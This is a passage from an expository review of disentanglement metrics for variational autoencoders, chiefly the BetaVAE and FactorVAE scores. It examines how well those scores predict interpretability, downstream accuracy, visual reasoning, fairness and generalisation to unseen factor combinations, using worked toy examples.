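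The researchers also listened to a few people thinking aloud as they worked. One participant realised that two of the VAE's sliders for dSprites moved the shape diagonally, found this confusing and had to experiment at random. A rotated code looks roughly like this to a user, because each slider changes both the x-position and the y-position. As the toy examples showed, both scores can be 100% for a rotated code, so a high score doesn't rule out a fault that makes a model harder to use.

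The third dataset, MNIST's handwritten digits, has no known list of factors. 105 workers each tried one model. With five continuous dimensions, they solved 38% of questions with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 62% with a β-TCVAE and 73% with a β-TCVAE that had also learned from digit labels. This order matches what researchers would expect. The true gap may be larger, because the study excluded workers who solved no questions, and more workers dropped out with the hardest models.

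However, some user tests don't measure understanding. In a simpler task, participants looked at example images or latent traversals and guessed whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high. On Sinelines with example images, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder but 65% for the true factors. Participants had matched pictures without working out what the dimensions meant. Circular factors were especially hard to guess, because a rotation near 0° looks almost the same as one near 360°.

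Ross and colleagues knew of no earlier work that compared disentanglement measures with human understanding. Their results support the general idea that disentangled codes are easier to use, but they don't show that a model with a FactorVAE score of 0.9 is easier to use than one with a score of 0.8.

### A mathematical definition of interpretability

Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, define interpretability without reference to a user. They argue that independent and informative dimensions can still fail to match human concepts, so an evaluator must supply the concepts in advance. A dimension z_i is then fully interpretable with respect to a concept y_k if

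I(z_i; y_k) = H(z_i) = H(y_k)

A latent dimension z_i is fully interpretable if it determines a factor y_k and contains no other information. If it also contains other information, it is only partially interpretable.

One of their metrics, JEMMIG, measures how far a code falls short of this. For each concept, let z_a be the dimension with the most information about it and z_b the runner-up. Then

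JEMMIG(y_k) = H(z_a, y_k) − I(z_a; y_k) + I(z_b; y_k)

Lower JEMMIG values are better, and a perfect code gets 0. In the earlier example, a single dimension stores two independent digits as one two-digit number and gets a perfect MIG. The joint entropy of the dimension and the first digit is ln 100, their mutual information is ln 10, and there is no runner-up, so JEMMIG is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Unlike MIG, JEMMIG therefore penalizes the code for storing both digits in one dimension.

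This definition of interpretability is stricter than either score because it requires a dimension to reveal the factor's value. The code z_k = |v_k| fails, for example, because it loses the sign of v_k. But the definition still allows codes that are hard for a person to use. If a dimension stores the 32 x-positions of dSprites in scrambled order, it determines the position exactly and contains nothing else, so it is fully interpretable by this definition. Yet a user who gradually changed this dimension would see the shape jump around the image. The dimension would also count as disentangled under both the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores.

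### Do high-scoring codes make prediction easier?

The simplest test of usefulness is whether another program can learn to predict the factors from the code. To test the models from their large comparison, Locatello and colleagues trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled examples and measured the average accuracy over all factors.

On dSprites and its variants, all metrics except the modularity score correlated with accuracy. Most metrics also did on Shapes3D, though less strongly. The correlation was weaker or absent on other datasets, such as Cars3D. Even where there was a correlation, Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether disentanglement itself helped, because a code that contains more information about the factors tends to get both better scores and more accurate predictions, whether or not it separates them.

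Supporters of disentanglement claim that disentangled codes reduce the number of labelled examples a program needs to learn a task. To test this, Locatello and colleagues divided a program's accuracy after training on 100 examples by its accuracy after training on 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The main exceptions were the DCI Disentanglement and MIG scores on Shapes3D when the program used decision trees.

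This ratio can be misleading. An almost useless code that allows 20% accuracy with both 100 and 10,000 examples has a perfect ratio of 1, while a much better code that allows 60% with 100 examples and 90% with 10,000 has a ratio of only 0.67. Locatello and colleagues saw this in some AnnealedVAE models, which had high ratios because their accuracy was low throughout. They also warn that few of their models were well disentangled, so the results might differ for better ones.

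Disentanglement may not matter much when the task is to predict one factor at a time. If a code mixes two factors by rotation, logistic regression can undo the mixing with suitable weights. The benefit of disentanglement should be clearer in tasks that require comparing several factors across images.

### Abstract visual reasoning

Van Steenkiste and colleagues designed such a task, based on a common type of intelligence test. A program receives a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing and chooses the missing image from six candidates. One, two or three factors stay constant within each row, and they are the same factors in every row. For example, all the objects in a row might have the same colour, with a different colour for each row. The program must identify which factors stay constant in the complete rows and choose the candidate that continues the pattern.

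The researchers trained 360 VAEs on Shapes3D and a modified dSprites, then trained ten reasoning networks on the codes of each VAE, 3,600 in total. They recorded these networks' accuracy at several stages of training and compared it with the VAEs' scores on five disentanglement metrics.

During the first 20,000 training steps, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated highly with accuracy, and the FactorVAE score had the highest correlation of the five scores. DCI Disentanglement correlated slightly less, and MIG and SAP only weakly. The FactorVAE score also predicted early accuracy much better than the VAE's reconstruction error did, so the correlation is not simply due to high-scoring codes containing more information.

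After 100,000 steps, the strong correlation disappeared for all five metrics, and reconstruction error became the better predictor. The networks had apparently learned to use entangled codes. Disentanglement therefore made learning faster but did not clearly improve the final result. Even the faster learning took many puzzles, since each step used 32 new ones and 20,000 steps used 640,000.

This is the strongest evidence that the two scores predict something useful, but the task closely resembles the way the scores are computed. An evaluator computes a FactorVAE vote by fixing one factor in a batch of images and finding the dimension that varies least. A network solving a puzzle must likewise find what stays constant in a row of three images. Van Steenkiste and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that both scores measure how the code responds when one factor stays fixed and the others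 vary. A high score may be less informative about tasks that do not involve such comparisons.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the Shapes3D experiment with models that learned from pairs of related images. Its results also showed a benefit only when the reasoning network had seen few puzzles.

### Fairness

Disentanglement may also help keep a sensitive property, such as a person's sex, from influencing predictions about something else. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) studies the case where the target and the sensitive property are independent, but a classifier is given only data that depend on both.

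A small example shows how unfairness can arise in this case. Let the target be whether v_1 is positive, where v_1 is standard normal, and let the sensitive property v_2 be −1 or +1 with equal probability. Suppose that a classifier sees only

z_1 = 0.8v_1 + 0.6v_2

and answers "yes" if z_1 is positive. It says yes for 77% of people with v_2 = +1 and for only 23% of people with v_2 = −1, although the correct answer is yes for half of each group.

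In the experiments, more disentangled codes were consistently associated with fairer predictions across many models and datasets. This association also appeared to hold after accounting for prediction accuracy. In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's doctoral thesis, DCI Disentanglement correlated most strongly with fairness, followed by MIG, the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score, SAP and the modularity score. Locatello warns that this order could change with a different set of models.

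The two scores thus came first in the reasoning study but only third and fourth here. One reason may be that they can be high even when each dimension mixes several factors. Adding a second dimension, z_2 = 0.6v_1 − 0.8v_2, to the example gives a code for which both scores are 100%. A classifier could make perfectly fair predictions from 0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2, which equals v_1, but one that relied on z_1 alone would be as unfair as before.

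### New combinations of factors

Another hope is that a model with a disentangled code can handle combinations of factors that it has never seen. If a model has learned about squares and about the right side of the image separately, it should be able to represent a square on the right. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by removing certain combinations from the training data of VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAE models. They then asked the models to reconstruct three kinds of unseen images:

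- **One missing combination of all the factors.** For example, the training data for dSprites left out only small ellipses in one corner within a certain range of orientations. All models succeeded.
- **All images with a particular pair of values.** For example, the training data contained no squares on the right side, although other shapes appeared there. All models failed.
- **Values outside the training range.** For example, the training data contained no shapes at all on the right side. All models failed.

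The degree of disentanglement, which the researchers measured with Eastwood and Williams' method, affected the kind of errors the models made but not their success. When the training data had no squares on the right side, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while disentangled models drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

Montero and colleagues trained a decoder directly on the true factor values, which would score 100% on both the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. This decoder also failed to draw the factor combinations left out of training. Both scores test only the encoder's output, so they could not have predicted this failure.

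The encoder can fail as well. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, trained models on a task that led to highly disentangled codes, then examined the codes of images with unseen combinations of factor values. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the encoder often gave these images codes close to those of combinations it had seen. For example, it might give a square on the right side a code close to that of an ellipse.

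The two scores can miss this fault even if the evaluator includes the unseen images. Suppose that a code for dSprites stores every factor in its own dimension and that the shape dimension is −1 for squares, 0 for ellipses and 1 for hearts. If every square on the right side mistakenly gets the value 0, a sixth of all images have the wrong shape. When the evaluator fixes the shape to a square, half of the batch has the value −1 and the other half 0. The shape dimension then has a normalised variance of 0.53, which is still the lowest of any dimension. When the evaluator fixes any other factor, that factor's dimension has no variance. The FactorVAE score is therefore 100% in large batches, and so is the BetaVAE score for large L.

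Other studies of VAEs broadly agree. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), two earlier studies found that disentanglement was uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with success on new combinations. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship as unclear, and mentions that a highly disentangled model can fail when factors interact.

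### Has the model found the true factors?

Higgins and colleagues presented β-VAE as a way to discover the factors behind images without supervision. The impossibility theorem by Locatello and colleagues limits this claim. The theorem is easiest to follow for a code with two dimensions and the usual prior, under which z_1 and z_2 are independent and standard normal. Suppose that a model has found the true factors, so that z_1 = v_1 and z_2 = v_2, and define a second code:

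ẑ_1 = 0.6z_1 − 0.8z_2, ẑ_2 = −0.8z_1 − 0.6z_2

This is a rotation combined with a reflection, so it preserves distance from the origin. Since the prior density depends only on that distance, the new dimensions are also independent and standard normal. Applying the transformation to ẑ gives z again.

A second decoder can therefore turn ẑ back into z and then generate the same image as the original decoder. For example, the image with the code (1, 0) in the original model has the code (0.6, −0.8) in the second. Both models have the same prior and generate the same distribution of images, but each dimension of ẑ depends on both factors.

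The theorem extends this argument to any prior with independent, continuous dimensions. For factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, the construction has three steps:

1. Convert each dimension to a standard normal variable with the inverse of the normal distribution function. This turns the code (0.84, 0.50) into about (1, 0).
2. Apply a matrix that preserves distances and has no zero entries, such as the one above. The result is (0.6, −0.8).
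3. Convert each dimension back with the normal distribution function. The new code is about (0.73, 0.21).

The new dimensions are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both factors.

An algorithm that sees only images can find the disentangled code only if its built-in assumptions, such as the network architecture or the form of the encoder's noise, suit the data. The theorem does not rule this out. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit, and VAEs do often separate position from size on dSprites.

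The theorem does not invalidate the BetaVAE or FactorVAE score, because both use labels, which provide information that the images alone do not contain. An evaluator who knows v_1 and v_2 can fix one of them and observe that every dimension of the second code still varies.

However, the two scores use the labels too coarsely to distinguish these codes. The second code is an unequal mixture like the earlier toy examples, so both codes get 100% on both scores. Labels make it possible to check whether a model has found the listed factors, but a perfect score from either method does not prove that it has.

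### Is one dimension per factor the wrong target?

Some researchers question whether a model should store each factor in a single dimension. A 2018 definition by another team that included Higgins starts from transformations, such as moving or rotating an object. In Do and Tran's informal summary, a code is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, which can have several dimensions each, and each kind of transformation affects only one subspace.

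Suppose a square that moves off the right edge of the image reappears on the left. Its horizontal position is then circular, like the angle discussed earlier, and a cosine and a sine can represent it without a jump at the edge.

The argument is even stronger for solid objects, because rotations about different axes do not commute. Turning a book forwards and then sideways leaves it in a different orientation from making the same turns in the reverse order. Under the symmetry-based definition, orientation in three dimensions is therefore a single property that cannot be divided. An evaluator who listed three angles as separate factors would be testing the model for a separation that the rotations do not have.

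The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are partly compatible with this view. They do not penalise a code for storing a factor as a sine and a cosine. But the scores still depend on individual dimensions, whereas the subspaces of the symmetry-based definition can lie at any angle to the axes. For two independent circular positions with angles a and b, consider the code

z_1 = (cos a + cos b)/√2, z_2 = (cos a − cos b)/√2
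z_3 = (sin a + sin b)/√2, z_4 = (sin a − sin b)/√2

This code has a separate plane for each position, so it is disentangled under the symmetry-based definition. But fixing either position halves the variance of all four dimensions, so both scores are 50%, the chance level.

Conversely, a high score on either metric does not show that a code reflects the symmetries of the data. Tonnaer developed a metric for a linear version of the definition, in which every transformation acts on the code as a matrix, and found that common VAE methods did not learn such codes. But the β-VAE had high BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on the images of a moving square, as described in the previous section.

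The symmetry-based approach also has drawbacks. Do and Tran consider its definition similar in spirit to theirs but less convenient for designing models and metrics. The definition also fits some factors poorly. For example, no natural transformation turns a square into a heart, and an object at its maximum size can't grow. The practical benefits have been inconsistent so far. Tonnaer's symmetry-based model handled unseen combinations somewhat better than ordinary VAEs on the square images, but not on the other datasets.

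Single dimensions also have a practical advantage for editing images by hand. With separate sliders for the cosine and the sine, a person has to move both together, because moving only one takes the code off the circle and gives the decoder an input unlike any in its training. With a single slider for position, every setting is valid, although there is one jump at the edge. The single dimension may therefore be the better code for this purpose, even if it represents the symmetry less faithfully.
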